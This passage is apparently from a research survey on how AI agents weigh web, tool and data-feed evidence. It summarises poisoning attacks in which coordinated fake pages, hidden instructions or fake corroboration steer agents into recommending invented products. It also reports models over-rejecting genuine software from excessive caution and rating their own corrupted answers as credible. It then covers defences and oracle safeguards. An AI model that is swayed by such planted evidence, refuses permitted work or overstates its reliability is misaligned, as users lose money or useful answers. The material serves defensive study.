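| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
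| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.4% | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Average | 13.4% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |

The other three attacks rarely worked. Instructions hidden in a page succeeded in 0.3% of cases, false evidence hidden the same way succeeded in 2.4%, and a snippet that didn't match its page succeeded in 1.2%.

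In another test on Gemini 3 Flash, Chen and colleagues varied the number of fake pages. The pages misled the model in 39% of cases with one fake source, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single institutional source two or three times and changing the pages' position in the results both had almost no effect. Discounting the copies was correct, but the model treated different names as different authors, which is the mistake a Sybil attack exploits.

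The most resistant models avoided the fakes in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged them as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining results. GPT-5.4 mini searched only 1.36 times per question on average and seems to have relied on what it had learned in training. Relying on training may work for questions about established products, but it can't help an agent that needs this morning's exchange rate. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched 4.90 times per question, yet attacks worked on it 9.1% of the time.

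When an attacker's citation chain failed to win a recommendation, it still moved the answer noticeably towards the attacker's aim in 15.0% of cases. Asking a model to review its own answer is a weak safeguard. On consumer technology questions, models rated the credibility of their own corrupted answers at 0.61 out of 1, while a separate judge rated it at 0.30.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score comes from 264 attacks. If these were independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, and the uncertainty is larger because each of the 44 questions was used six times. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the fake pages and judged the answers, and was also one of the models tested, which could have inflated its score. However, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with all the judgements in a sample, and the main patterns held when Claude rewrote the fake pages.

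### Rejecting genuine products

An agent can avoid every fake by trusting nothing, so Chen and colleagues also tested whether models reject real software. They asked two models to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a program that runs a personal AI assistant, in ten high-stakes situations. With no fake pages in the results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight of the ten cases and didn't give a useful answer in any of them.

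GPT-5.4 mini gave a sound answer in all ten cases. But when three fake pages promoted a nonexistent add-on, it recommended the add-on every time and gave the command to install it. Across OpenClaw and two similar systems, it accepted 17 of 18 invented add-ons, while the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16 and Claude accepted none.

GPT-5.4 mini had resisted more than 99% of the attacks in the main test, so a good score on one kind of question may not predict performance on another. Claude's excessive caution may also be limited to certain cases, since it made no false rejections in three checks on another assistant or in eight on ordinary developer tools. An agent's designer should therefore test the model on the decisions it will make, using both genuine and fake offers.

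### Getting fake pages into the results

SearchGEO assumes that the attacker's pages have already reached the search results, so it measures what an agent does with fake pages but not how often it will meet them. Getting fake pages into the results is sometimes easy. In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake reviews of it across the web. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*).

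In *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, Southern (2026) reports that researchers posted about a made-up concept on websites that AI search tools cite, and four tools cited it within a week. The researchers' attempts with most other topics failed. A made-up concept has no genuine pages to compete with, which may explain the difference.

Chatbots also pick up fake websites that researchers didn't plant. The company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky shops, such as sites impersonating real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that 57% of the answers with a risky shop recommended it, only 9% warned the shopper away, and the rest showed it without comment.

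### Newer models

Fake pages still mislead some models released since SearchGEO. In September 2026, Bi and colleagues tested ten agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They mixed 770 fake pages about invented brands with 72,039 real pages and asked the agents 120 shopping questions. The fake pages presented the same false claim in three versions: a bare assertion, a natural-looking guide or review, and a page with fake ratings, certificates and reports.

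After Claude Opus 4.8 saw a page about an invented brand, it recommended the brand 29.7% of the time with bare assertions, 38.6% with guides and 51.6% with fake corroboration. Across the ten agents, the rates ranged from 26.6% to 69.4%.

These figures don't show that Claude Opus 4.8 is worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored zero in SearchGEO. Bi and colleagues counted even a weak recommendation, such as calling the brand "worth considering", and left out runs in which the agent never saw it. The two studies also used different questions and fake pages.

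Another test found a large gap between models. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes 6,156 shopping trips by nine models. Overall, they bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time, and only Claude Opus never did.

### Preferences for particular sources

Models also favour some sources over others before they compare what the sources say. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, showed 12 models pairs of texts that had the same meaning but different source names, and asked which was better. Several models consistently preferred certain sources, and the larger models had stronger preferences.

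Some of the models' preferences are sensible. They chose a paper labelled as from the *New England Journal of Medicine* over an alternative 96% of the time when the subject was health, but only 19% of the time when it was computer vision. Other preferences are hard to defend. Models sometimes treated a source differently when its age was given as a founding year instead of a number of years, and some preferred news sources with fewer followers.

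Khan and colleagues then used real news stories about 3,855 events, with three articles on each event, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names between the articles noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect on their preference for certain outlets, and sometimes strengthened it. An attacker who can pass as a favoured outlet therefore has an advantage in getting its content chosen.

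In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) measured the effect when agents search for themselves. Twelve agents handled 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. A separate model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing where the result came from. The researchers also moved every result through every position in the list, so that a source couldn't gain from appearing first.

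Every agent preferred some sources and avoided others, even when their offers met the same requirements. In some pairs, one offer met one fewer requirement than the other. When an agent chose only one of the two, it took the worse offer 68% of the time if that offer came from a source it preferred and the better one came from a source it avoided. It took the worse offer 19% of the time if both sources were neutral, and 2% of the time if it avoided the source of the worse offer and preferred the source of the better one. These figures are medians across agents and types of request.

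The source names influenced which offers the models chose. When Song and colleagues swapped the sources shown for two shopping offers, models chose the same offer more often under the preferred name, by 19 to 65 percentage points depending on the model.

A familiar name can be useful evidence when information is missing. If an offer doesn't state a price, a shop's reputation for low prices is a reasonable guide. But when the researchers added the same suitable price to both offers, five models still picked the preferred shop between 59% and 94% of the time.

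Training can create such habits. Song and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products from invented shops. If one shop had the better product in 80% of the pairs, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the products were equally good. If it had the better product in 20%, they chose it 25% to 29% of the time. A model could similarly learn to favour a data provider that is usually right, and keep favouring it even when it is wrong.

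### Recognising authority

*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested whether models can tell which websites are authoritative. It measured the authority of 10,000 websites by PageRank, a score that rises when important sites link to a site. Five fairly small open models ranked lists of sites. The study then correlated their rankings with PageRank, where 1 means an exact match and 0 means no relationship.

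The best result, about 0.75, came from Qwen3 32B when it compared sites in pairs using only their addresses. Adding text from the pages lowered this to 0.70 and worsened results in most other settings. When the smaller Qwen3 8B ranked whole lists, adding the text cut its correlation from 0.54 to 0.20. Polished writing may have reduced the models' use of prior information about the site.

Links to a site measure its prominence more than its accuracy, and a well-run local weather station's site may have very few. Yao and colleagues found that selecting documents by authority improved answers to 120 yes-or-no questions. But they chose subjects such as medicine, where less authoritative sites are likely to mislead, so the method may help less in other subjects.

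Repetition can also outweigh authority. Schuster (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that 13 open models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media, until the claim from the less credible source was repeated. Repetition made almost no difference in SearchGEO, but that test used a single model and repeated an institutional source, so the two findings don't contradict each other. An agent should still remove duplicates before its model reads the search results. Schuster's remedy reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences.

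### Tool results and plain text

Agents often save notes and read them back later. A guess that an agent wrote down on Monday can return on Friday as a database record with a number and a date, and look like something it had checked. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested whether this packaging matters to Claude Opus 5. The model had to give the colour code of a named item or abstain, and the only code it received was false:

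| Where the false code appeared | 9 August | 13 August | 14 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier statement by the model | 0 of 22 | 0 of 24 | – |
| A tool result | 14 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 57 of 60 |
| A tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 | – | – |
| Plain text in the user's message | – | – | 60 of 60 |

In the first two studies, the tool result looks much more persuasive. In the third, the user's message told the model in advance to inspect both a tool result and a plain-text record, and the model accepted the false code from either one almost every time. Being told to use a record seems to matter more than the record's format. It also wasn't unreasonable for the model to repeat the code, since nothing contradicted it.

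The "unchecked" label didn't reduce false answers. When the code in the record was correct, the model gave it in only 3 of 12 cases with the label, compared with 11 of 12 without it. The labelled record also had other added fields, so the label may not have caused the drop. Even so, designers shouldn't rely on such a label to stop an agent's model from using a doubtful record.

### Citations in another agent's answer

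An agent can easily mistake the citations in another agent's answer for proof. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) checked 761,495 citations from ten search models against the cited pages. They found that 30.6% misrepresented the page and 27.1% pointed to an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question.

Models that were good at choosing suitable sources were often bad at representing them accurately, and vice versa. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations were to unsuitable sources, but 42.3% misrepresented the source. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. A language model made these judgements, but they agreed well with human judgements in samples.

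An accurate citation doesn't show that the model used the source. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) traced what leads one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to add a citation. Whether it did so depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. An agent should therefore open the cited page and check the claim before acting on it.

### Telling the model to be careful

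The simplest defence is to instruct the agent to question sources and cross-check claims. In SearchGEO, this instruction cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% on DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7.

Bi and colleagues found much larger differences between models. These are some of their rates for recommending an invented brand, without and with a warning about fake pages:

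| Model | Bare assertion | Natural-looking guide | Fake corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% → 10.9% | 32.3% → 24.2% | 35.9% → 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% → 17.2% | 38.6% → 19.6% | 51.6% → 33.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 26.6% → 25.0% | 45.2% → 24.6% | 31.7% → 23.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% → 33.3% | 47.6% → 49.2% | 46.8% → 42.9% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 59.4% → 54.7% | 63.8% → 51.7% | 65.1% → 46.8% |

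The warning made agents use search tools 1.82 more times per question and process about 25% more text on average. It also made all ten agents' answers slightly less useful. Bi and colleagues tested letting two of the models reason before answering, which reduced the rates by another 9 to 20 percentage points.

With the warning, the share of runs in which an agent found independent evidence about the fake brand rose from about 2% to 17%. Bi and colleagues conclude that such checks rarely led an agent to correct itself. But their counts suggest that agents usually corrected themselves when they checked, and that they seldom checked after accepting the brand. Only 23 of the warned runs show an agent accepting the brand and then finding independent evidence, and in 17 of those it dropped the brand.

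A warning can also keep a model from acting on genuine requests. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices asking for things like payments or passwords, along with genuine versions, and had a simulated user ask the model to act on each one. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, a warning cut harmful actions from 29% to 7% but also cut legitimate ones from 89% to 48%. If 10 in every 1,000 notices were false, the warning would prevent about two harmful actions and about 400 legitimate ones, which is worthwhile only if a harmful action is nearly 200 times as bad as a missed legitimate one.

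Models don't always follow their own credibility ratings. Kanaan and colleagues asked each model to rate a notice's credibility before it decided what to do. The models still acted on false notices that they had rated untrustworthy in 27% to 99% of cases. Leaving out the rating raised the rate of harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average. Asking for a rating therefore helps, but ordinary software should enforce it, for example by holding any payment that depends on a notice with a low score.

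Stronger defences can have even worse side effects. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) tested 12 models and found that a single fake page at the top of the search results could get a fake product recommended. Of the four defences it tried, one increased recommendations of fake products and two suppressed most recommendations of legitimate ones.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

Many defences try to stop a model from obeying instructions in a web page. The agent's software labels the user's request as instructions and everything from the web as data, and the model is trained to follow only what is labelled as instructions. An agent that can make payments needs this protection, because otherwise whoever wrote a web page could choose whom the agent pays.

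Separating instructions from data does little against false evidence, because a fake review makes a claim that the model may believe and contains no command to ignore. In SearchGEO, hidden instructions worked on Gemini 3 Flash 2.3% of the time, while false evidence hidden in the same places worked 18.2% of the time. Fabricated agreement, which contained no instructions, worked 72.7% of the time. Chen and colleagues didn't measure the effect of this separation, but it could have prevented very few of the successful attacks, because hidden instructions succeeded in only 0.3% of cases across all models.

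### Answering from isolated groups of documents

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) presents RobustRAG, a method that limits the influence of a few fake pages. It divides the search results into separate groups and has the model answer from each group alone, so a fake page can corrupt only its own group's answer. It then combines the answers.

A model can limit the effect of fake search results by answering from each small group of results separately and then taking the most common answer. If three of ten results are fake and the other seven give the same date for an election, that date wins when the model reads each result separately. If the model reads the results in pairs, the three fakes could spoil three of the five answers and win the vote. Smaller groups are therefore safer, but a model that reads one page at a time can't combine facts from several pages.

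The method suits questions with one right answer better than requests for recommendations. Seven honest reviewers might recommend seven different fitness trackers, and three fake pages that agree would then win. Isolation also prevents the model from comparing pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to have spotted coordinated fakes by comparing them. A separate program could check the pages for suspicious similarities before the model answers.

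*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) adds weights to document sampling, so that documents with a higher search rank or reliability score are more likely to be included. This helps if the weights come from the agent's own checks, but if they come from search rank, an attacker who gets fake pages to the top of the results gains influence.

### Checking outside the search results

The defences so far all work on the same search results, and adding a second model doesn't change that. Kota's three models made many of the same mistakes after reading the same packet. Chen and colleagues argue that agents need tools to trace where each page came from, test whether agreeing pages are independent and follow citations back to their origin, but they haven't built or tested such tools.

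Bronder shows that a reliable check can prevent false answers. In a separate run, Claude Opus 5 had a tool for looking up the correct colour code. It used the tool in all 144 conversations and never gave a false answer, although the record it had received was wrong in 96 of them. Few real sources are always right, as this tool was, but for many payments an agent can make a check that is nearly as reliable, such as looking up a company in the official register or confirming an invoice through contact details it already had on file.

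## Deciding how much to rely on a reading

Looking up a company in a register or calling a supplier back makes a reading more likely to be true, but never certain. The agent still has to decide whether the reading is likely enough to be true to act on, and that depends on what the agent could lose or gain.

### The action threshold

Suppose that acting on a reading brings a gain $G$ if the reading is true and a loss $L$ if it is false, while doing nothing brings neither. If $p$ is the probability that the reading is true, acting pays on average when

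$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

With a possible loss of $50,000 and a possible gain of $1,000, the threshold is 50,000/51,000, or about 98%. The agent needs odds better than 50 to 1.

The same reading can be good enough for one decision and not for another. In Kota's test, answers on which three models agreed with high confidence were right 97.87% of the time. An agent that risked $50,000 to gain $1,000 on each such answer would lose about $86 per decision on average. If the possible loss and gain were equal, the agent would only need to be right more than 50% of the time, so even the split votes, which were right 57.8% of the time, would be worth acting on.

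$G$ should include any harm that acting prevents, such as a late-payment penalty. $L$ should include only what the agent can't get back. If it usually recovers half of a mistaken payment, the $50,000 loss becomes $25,000 and the threshold falls to 96%. If one loss could bankrupt the agent's owner, an average is a poor guide, and the agent should risk less money.

The probability also has to be specific to the subject. The models in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* were right about 93% of the time on sports but 58% on companies, so an agent relying on their overall score of 83% would underestimate their accuracy on sports and overestimate it on companies.

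### When another check is worth its price

Suppose a check passes a share $a$ of true readings and a share $b$ of false ones, and the agent acts only if the reading passes. Its expected result is

$$p\,a\,G - (1-p)\,b\,L$$

The check is worth the difference between this and the best the agent could do without it. Here are some values for a check that passes 98% of true readings and 10% of false ones, with the same $50,000 loss and $1,000 gain:

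| Probability before the check | Best result without it | Best result with it | Most the check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 (hold) | $0 (hold) | $0 |
| 90% | $0 (hold) | $382 | $382 |
| 97% | $0 (hold) | $801 | $801 |
| 99.9% | $949 | $974 | $25 |
| 99.99% | $995 | $995 | $0 |

A check is useless if no result would change the agent's decision. If a reading has a 50% probability of being correct, passing the check raises that only to 91%, and the agent still does not act. When the probability starts at 99.99%, the agent acts even if the reading fails the check, because the probability is still 99.6%. Checking against a second website that copies the first is also useless, because the copy matches false readings as often as true ones.

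The cost of a check includes the money lost while waiting for it. Kota estimates that an automated answer from UMA's bot costs about half a cent, while UMA's voters take 48 to 96 hours to resolve a disputed question. If the opportunity loses $300 of its value each day, a three-day wait costs $900, which is more than the check is worth at any probability in the table.

### A second test for attackers

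The threshold doesn't account for an attacker who waits until a large payment depends on the reading, so the agent also needs to check that the most anyone could gain by deceiving it is less than the cost of corruption.

A thermometer that is right 99.9% of the time is accurate enough for a $50,000 payment, but it is too easy to manipulate if anyone can heat it with a hair dryer.

The agent can estimate the cost of corruption from the stake that dishonest voters would forfeit, the future income that a data seller would lose, or the money needed to move a market. If it can't estimate the cost, it should assume the cost is low. When a reading fails the test, the agent can risk less on it or require another source that an attacker would have to corrupt separately.

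Passing the test doesn't guarantee safety, because some attackers misjudge their profits. Rekt's *Venus Protocol* reports that the attacker who manipulated the token THE spent nine months accumulating it, and BlockSec's *Venus Thena (THE) Incident* (2026) reports that the attacker still lost money. An agent therefore also needs controls that limit the damage when it is wrong.

### Caps

A cap on how much money can depend on one source in a given period limits what the agent can lose from one mistake and what an attacker can gain. The period should be at least as long as the agent usually takes to discover a false reading, or an attacker could collect the full amount several times. A cap doesn't lower the threshold for relying on a reading, since halving a trade halves both the possible loss and the possible gain.

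A cap also has to count all assets, however they arrive. Venus capped deposits at 14.5 million THE, but an attacker bypassed the limit by sending tokens straight to the contract. According to *THE Market Incident Post-Mortem*, the attacker's collateral reached 53.2 million THE, 3.67 times the cap.

Evidence that caps help lenders is encouraging but weak. Zbandut and Goldstein cite a study of the lenders Aave and Compound from 2021 to 2024. In older versions on Ethereum, a 1% rise in forced sales of collateral was associated with a 0.01% fall in the money the lenders held. In newer versions on Arbitrum, which cap individual types of collateral, the same rise was associated with a 0.07% increase. But Arbitrum is also cheaper and faster than Ethereum, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the caps.

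### Bounds on plausible change

A bound rejects a reading that differs too much from recent ones. The lender Moonwell lacked an effective bound in November 2025, when its Chainlink feed priced a single token, wrsETH, at about 1.65 million ether, or $5.8 billion. An attacker exploited the error within 30 seconds and left Moonwell with almost $3.7 million of bad debt, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great. Even a bound that allowed the price to rise a hundredfold would have rejected that reading.

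US stock exchanges have used price bands since 2013. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains how they work (LULD stands for "limit up-limit down"):

1. The system averages a stock's trades over the past five minutes to get a reference price.
2. It sets a band around that price, normally 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others. Trades outside the band can't go through.
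3. If the best offer to buy reaches the top of the band, or the best offer to sell reaches the bottom, a 15-second wait begins.
4. If traders don't fill or withdraw the offer in that time, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes.

Only 11% of these 97,195 waits in 2025 led to a pause. An agent can likewise wait a few seconds and request a new reading before it raises an alarm.

The bands seem to work. Hughes, Ritter and Zhang found in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility* that large, brief price swings were less common under the bands than when individual stocks had no such limits.

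However, a bound is only as accurate as its reference price. When a stock didn't trade in its opening auction, the original system could set its first band around an inaccurate price. Hughes's *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the "Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan* found that pauses fell by more than 75% after regulators corrected this, which suggests that most of the earlier pauses were unnecessary. On 24 August 2015, the exchanges halted trading more than 1,000 times in 327 exchange-traded products, according to Financial Advisor. They later changed how trading resumes after a pause to make the reopening price more accurate.

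The bands also depend on software. On 3 June 2024, the system that combines prices from US exchanges had a faulty update, and the New York Stock Exchange halted about 40 stocks by mistake. Bradham, Doherty and Reinicke (2024) report in *An apparent NYSE malfunction caused Berkshire Hathaway stock to plunge 99%* that about a dozen trades in Berkshire's Class A shares went through at $185.10. The shares had last closed at $627,400. The exchange said it would cancel the trades, but an agent that pays on a blockchain can seldom count on having a payment reversed.

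Wide bands let through bad trades, while narrow ones interrupt genuine price changes, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2019) explains in an order that made the bands permanent. The SEC approved narrower bands for the first 15 minutes of the day, although the exchanges' data suggested that waits and pauses in stocks could quadruple in that period. The exchanges expected traders to adapt. In 2025, those 15 minutes were 4% of the trading day but had 17% of the pauses. An agent should expect more false alarms when prices normally move fast, and take that into account when setting its bounds.

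A known limit can also change people's behaviour. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) model market-wide trading halts and show that prices become more volatile as a halt approaches, which makes the halt more likely. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that two days of halts in January 2016 failed to stabilise the market and delayed price discovery. But the US exchanges' own Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts of March 2020 appeared to calm the market without causing harm. An agent can largely avoid the problem by keeping its limits private.

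### A price cap that caused forced sales

Aave accepts wstETH, a token backed by ether that earns interest, as collateral. The token's exchange rate normally rises slowly, so Aave limits how fast its recorded rate can rise:

$$\text{cap} = r_0 + g\,(t - t_0)$$

Here $r_0$ is the exchange rate at an earlier time $t_0$, $t$ is the current time, and $g$ is the fastest growth that Aave allows. The cap protects lenders from an attacker who inflates the value of the collateral.

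On 10 March 2026, a new automated agent made its first update to this cap. Chaos Labs, which ran the agent, explains in *Post-Mortem* (2026) that the agent tried to raise $r_0$ from 1.1572 to 1.2282, the rate seven days earlier. But another safeguard in the contract let $r_0$ rise by only 3% every three days, so it reached only 1.1919. Nothing limited the change to $t_0$, which the agent set to seven days earlier as planned. The formula therefore added seven days' growth to a much older rate, and the cap was 1.1939, about 2.85% below the real rate.

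Aave then undervalued honest borrowers' collateral, and 34 accounts lost 10,938 wstETH, worth about $26.6 million, in forced sales. Buyers made about 499 ether from the sales. Aave recovered some of this and planned to compensate the borrowers.

Chaos Labs blamed a configuration error, not a flaw in the design. In *Post-Mortem*, its review for Aave, LlamaRisk replied that the 3% limit was a known rule that the agent should have followed. It recommended simulating each update first and checking that the new cap was above the current exchange rate, a simple check that would have caught the error. LlamaRisk also asked for the power to co-sign updates. This would give it a larger role at Aave, but a second party that can reject a change is still a sensible safeguard.

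### Delays and stops

A delay gives people time to expose a false reading before the agent does something it can't undo. The delay should apply to payments and to changes that increase risk, but not to emergency stops.

Moonwell had another pricing error in February 2026, this time for the token cbETH. Within four minutes, a risk manager noticed it and cut the borrowing limit almost to zero. But correcting the price required a five-day vote and waiting period, so forced sales of borrowers' collateral continued. Borrowers lost about 1,096 cbETH, and Moonwell was left with $1.78 million of bad debt, according to Rekt's *Moonwell*. Moonwell needed a way to suspend those sales immediately while the price correction was pending.

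It should be harder for an agent to resume using a data source than to stop using it. Venus rejected the inflated price of the THE token for about 37 minutes but accepted it once its two feeds agreed. If a person had needed to approve the restart, the attack might have failed.

If a source goes down, the agent should switch to a backup only if the backup meets the same standard. Switching worked for the US exchanges in June 2024 because the backup data centre ran a different version of the software and nobody was attacking it. At KelpDAO, the attackers had caused the outage and controlled the backup.

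Stopping also has drawbacks, so the designer should decide in advance how the agent will handle each kind of action when its data fails.

### Referral to a person

Human review is another check, so the formula for the value of a check applies. Paying an expert $200 makes sense at the 97% probability in the earlier table, but not at 99.9%.

Disagreement between models is a better reason for referral than low confidence. When Kota's models split two to one, they were right 57% of the time when their average confidence was high and 58% when it was low. An agent therefore shouldn't resolve a disagreement by trusting a confident model.

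Kota's filter would send 53% of questions to human reviewers, which is too many for most businesses. The agent can reduce the number by first running automatic rechecks and then referring only decisions with enough money at stake. The reviewer should see the original evidence, and if nobody answers, the agent should keep to the safe default it chose in advance.

### Comparing the mechanisms

Most of these mechanisms check only one step between the event and the agent, so an agent usually needs more than one:

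| Mechanism | What it establishes | What it assumes | Cheapest known defeat | Cost and delay | Data it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's signature | Who sent the data, and that nobody changed it | An honest publisher and a secret key | Tamper with the publisher's sensor | Almost free and immediate | Official figures, exchange prices |
| Notary or trusted hardware | What a website sent to someone else | An honest notary or a secure chip | Bribe one notary, or extract a chip's key with under $1,000 of equipment | Extra computing, usually seconds | Websites that don't sign |
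| Median of several feeds | A value within the range of the honest feeds | Fewer than half of the readings it combines are false | Break into something that most feeds share | Fees for each feed; updates from under a second to an hour apart | Widely traded prices, instrument readings |
| Time-averaged market price | What people paid over a period | Other traders correct false prices | Push up a token that nobody is watching | Cheap, but minutes behind a crash | Tokens with large markets |
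| Optimistic oracle | An answer that nobody disputed, or that voters chose | Someone checks, and liars lose more than they gain | Make a false claim in a market nobody watches, risking a $750 bond | Hours, or several days if disputed | Public events with clear rules |
| Reputation score | How a source has treated others | Real raters, and more to lose than to gain from lying | Buy fake ratings for under a cent each | Cheap to read, slow to build | Small, repeated purchases |
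| Truth discovery | Which sources are usually right | Most errors are unrelated | Get most sources to repeat one lie | Cheap, but needs many past answers | Large tables of facts from many sites |
| Admiralty-style grading | The source's record and the report's plausibility, separately | The grader knows where the report came from | Plant one forgery through two channels | Minutes to days of a person's time | Rare, one-off claims |
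| Language-model review | Whether the documents support a claim | One party doesn't control the documents | Publish three fake pages that agree | From about half a cent, in seconds | Sorting news and documents before a stronger check |

The following cases use invented figures to show how an agent might choose between them.

### A price for a trade

A seller offers an agent 10 ether at $2,970 each while the agent's price feed shows $3,000. If the feed is right, the agent gains $300 by buying. If the feed is out of date and ether has fallen to $2,850, it loses $1,200. Buying therefore gains money on average only if the probability that the feed is right is above 1,200/1,500, or 80%.

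The feed is wrong in this way only 1% of the time, so 80% seems easy to beat. But people are more likely to offer a bargain when the feed is too high. Suppose such an offer appears 2% of the time when the feed is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. The odds that the feed is right are then

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.02}{0.01 \times 0.50} \approx 4 \text{ to } 1$$

That is just under 80%, so the trade has no expected profit. Agreement from a second, independent feed that confirms 99% of correct prices and 10% of wrong ones would raise the odds to 39 to 1, or 97.5%, and the expected profit to about $260.

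The agent should take the median of three feeds that draw on different exchanges, reject any price more than five seconds old, and cap its purchases per hour. If the feeds disagree, it should decline the offer, which costs it at most the $300 gain. Waiting an hour or asking a person would not help, because the offer would be gone.

These feeds also pass the second test, since moving the price of ether on several large exchanges would cost far more than anyone could gain from this trade. A token that trades only in one small pool can fail it. In the $1 million pool from the earlier examples, an attacker can raise the price by 1% for about $25, which would cost the buyer about $250 on a $25,000 purchase. The agent should make only very small trades there, or none.

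### A public record for a payment

A death register lists the holder of a $50,000 life policy as dead. Paying promptly would save the insurer $1,000 in penalties, but the insurer couldn't recover a mistaken payment. The threshold for paying without further checks is therefore about a 98% probability that the holder is dead.

Fewer than one death report in 300 is wrong, which suggests that a given report is at least 99.7% likely to be correct. But the agent also has to match the report to the right person. If it is 97% sure of the match, the combined probability is 96.7%, and the agent should hold the payment.

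A check like the earlier one, which passes 98% of true records and 10% of false ones, would be worth about $780 here. The insurer could call the office that registered the death and write to the policyholder's last known address. If this costs $60 and the delay adds $100 in penalties, the check is clearly worthwhile. If the record passes, the probability that it is true rises to 99.7%. Asking a bank or credit bureau wouldn't help, because they may have copied the register.

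A fraudster could gain the full $50,000, and a forged death certificate might cost much less, so the register alone fails the second test. The agent should pay only into an account that the beneficiary registered before the reported death, and a person should approve the payment. This takes days, but an insurer can wait much longer than a trader.

### A news report for a portfolio change

A company keeps $1 million of its portfolio at one bank, above the deposit insurance limit. It has $400,000 in an ordinary account and $600,000 in a fixed-term deposit, and it would lose 20% of both if the bank failed. Moving the ordinary account costs $400, and breaking the fixed-term deposit costs $12,000.

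| | Cost of moving the money | Loss avoided if the bank fails | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | $400 | $80,000 | 0.5% |
| Fixed-term deposit | $12,000 | $120,000 | 10% |

Here $L$ is the cost of moving the money and $G$ is the loss avoided minus that cost, so the threshold is the cost divided by the loss avoided.

Suppose that before the news, the bank had a 0.2% chance of failing, and that each independent report is nine times as likely if the bank is failing as if it isn't. One report raises the probability to 1.8%, so the agent should move the money in the ordinary account at once, even though the report is probably false, but leave the fixed-term deposit alone. A second independent report raises the probability to 14%, which is enough to justify withdrawing the deposit early. If the second outlet only repeated the first, the probability stays at 1.8%.

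Before breaking the deposit, the agent should trace each report to its origin and look for a statement from the bank or its regulator. It should also wait about half an hour, because that would have been long enough to expose the false tariff story of April 2025. A language model can help sort the reports, but the model shouldn't count pages that agree as separate evidence.

The second test can't protect the agent here, because someone who has bet against the bank's shares could earn millions from a false story, whatever this company does. The agent has to limit its own loss instead, which is $400 for acting on one false report and $12,400 if it also breaks the deposit. If thousands of agents followed the same rule, though, a false story could start a run on a healthy bank.
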